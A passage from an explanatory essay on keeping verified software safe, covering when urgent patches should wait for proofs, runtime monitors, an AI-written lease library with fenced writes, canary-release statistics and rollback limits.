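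Keeping lists of assumptions secret would mostly disadvantage users, because an agent can find the verification boundary from the build files, as Kobeissi did for libcrux with simple tools. Developers can also have their own agents check everything on the list before release. Anthropic argues that the abilities that help attackers also help defenders find flaws and write safer software, which seems right for organisations that can install repairs quickly.

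Installing patches quickly is expensive. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times the previous year's figure, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Hendrix and Faler write that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. Rushed patches can also cause failures. Experts quoted by The Straits Times consider them a major cause of some recent outages, but this is a judgement about the general pattern, and attributing any particular outage to a patch requires separate evidence.

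Whether an urgent patch to verified software should wait for the proofs depends on what the patch changes. A repair to Java's Base64 decoder leaves the source code of AWS's engine and the assumed library contracts unchanged, so there is nothing to prove again. The team only has to test that the new runtime still meets those contracts. A repair to proved code requires new proofs, but a 14-day delay would be dangerous if attackers can build a working attack in three hours. In that case it seems better to release the repair, state clearly that this version is unverified, and restore the proofs as soon as possible.

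### What each safeguard can catch

Some projects rerun their proofs automatically on every code change. *Kani*, a paper about a verification tool for Rust, reports that this happens in Firecracker, which runs the virtual machines behind AWS Lambda, and in AWS's implementation of the QUIC network protocol. Saidi writes that AWS will also maintain the proofs of the Nitro Isolation Engine as it adds features. Rerunning proofs catches edits that break a proved property, within minutes if the proofs are fast, but not changes outside the project's files, such as the driver update.

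*Runtime monitors*, like the ones NASA writes in Copilot, can catch some of those changes. Scott and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that averages the last five temperature readings, so that a single bad reading has less effect, then turns the heating on if the average is below 18 degrees and off if it is above 21. They point out that a monitor may check a condition other than the one people care about, or its compiled code may not match its description. Their translation-validation tool addresses only the second problem.

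Krentsel and colleagues suggest that when AI agents write a program, they should also write a monitor for each important assumption that is observable. A monitor of available graphics memory could have given a warning as soon as the driver update took effect, perhaps before the program failed. Each alert needs a planned response, such as stopping a release or switching to a simpler program. If agents write monitors from an incomplete model, the monitors are likely to miss whatever the model omits, so operators also need measurements from an independent source. Some assumptions are very hard to monitor; for example, a program's own monitor would not normally detect someone timing its responses to learn a key.

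Where possible, it is better to remove the assumption. Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, does this in a small library that he describes in *A Correctness Approach for Modern Systems Software* (Brooker, 2026). The library manages *leases*, which are locks that expire. A lock lets one program at a time change some shared data, and the expiry prevents a crashed program from blocking the others forever. But a lease can fail like this:

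1. Program A has a lease that expires at second 10. At second 9, it checks that the lease is still valid.
2. A's machine is overloaded, and A pauses for 5 seconds.
3. At second 11, program B takes the lock and changes the data.
4. At second 14, A resumes and overwrites B's change.

A's check is therefore safe only if A acts within a stated maximum time. A may meet that limit on every machine when the program is new but miss it on a busier machine years later. Brooker's library also offers a *fenced write*, where the database accepts A's change only if A still owns the lock when the write takes effect, so it rejects the write in step 4 of the example. This works however long A pauses and however wrong its clock is.

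The library is an example of code that may run for years after very little human review. An AI agent wrote it in about a day, with around three hours of Brooker's time, and he has not read any of the implementation. He expects it to have the fewest bugs per line of any code in his 30-year career. The evidence is strong for such a small effort, and includes proofs about the core Rust code, an exhaustive search of about 10 million states of a small model, and simulations with injected failures, during which a checker confirms that the program takes only steps the formal model permits.

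The simulations use a stand-in for AWS's databases, built from written assumptions about how they behave. If a later version of a real database behaved differently, the simulations would still pass. It would make sense for any such project to also run the same tests against the real databases periodically.

*Staged release* limits the harm from faults the other methods miss. Krentsel and colleagues describe four stages: replaying recorded traffic, running the new version as a shadow, giving it to a small group of users, and gradually extending it to everyone. The third stage, known as a *canary release*, reliably catches common faults but not rare ones. If the large service sends 1% of its calls to a new version for an hour, that version handles 3.6 × 10¹⁰ calls, which have less than a 4% chance of triggering the one-in-a-trillion fault. Even if none of those calls fails, the rule of three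 implies that the failure rate could still be as high as one every 12 seconds once the new version handles all the traffic. Running the canary release for three and a half days would raise the chance of seeing the fault to about 95%.

A counter that overflows after 49.7 days can cause a failure long after a release appears to have succeeded. If a company starts all its servers on the same day, their counters will all overflow at about the same time. Starting them on different days is an easy precaution, because the company then sees the first failure while most of the servers still work.

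When something goes wrong, operators can *roll back* to the previous version. This works best for a program that only computes answers, like the authorization engine. Rolling back does not restore data that the new version has overwritten or make a leaked key secret again. If the new version was a security patch, rolling back also reintroduces the vulnerability.
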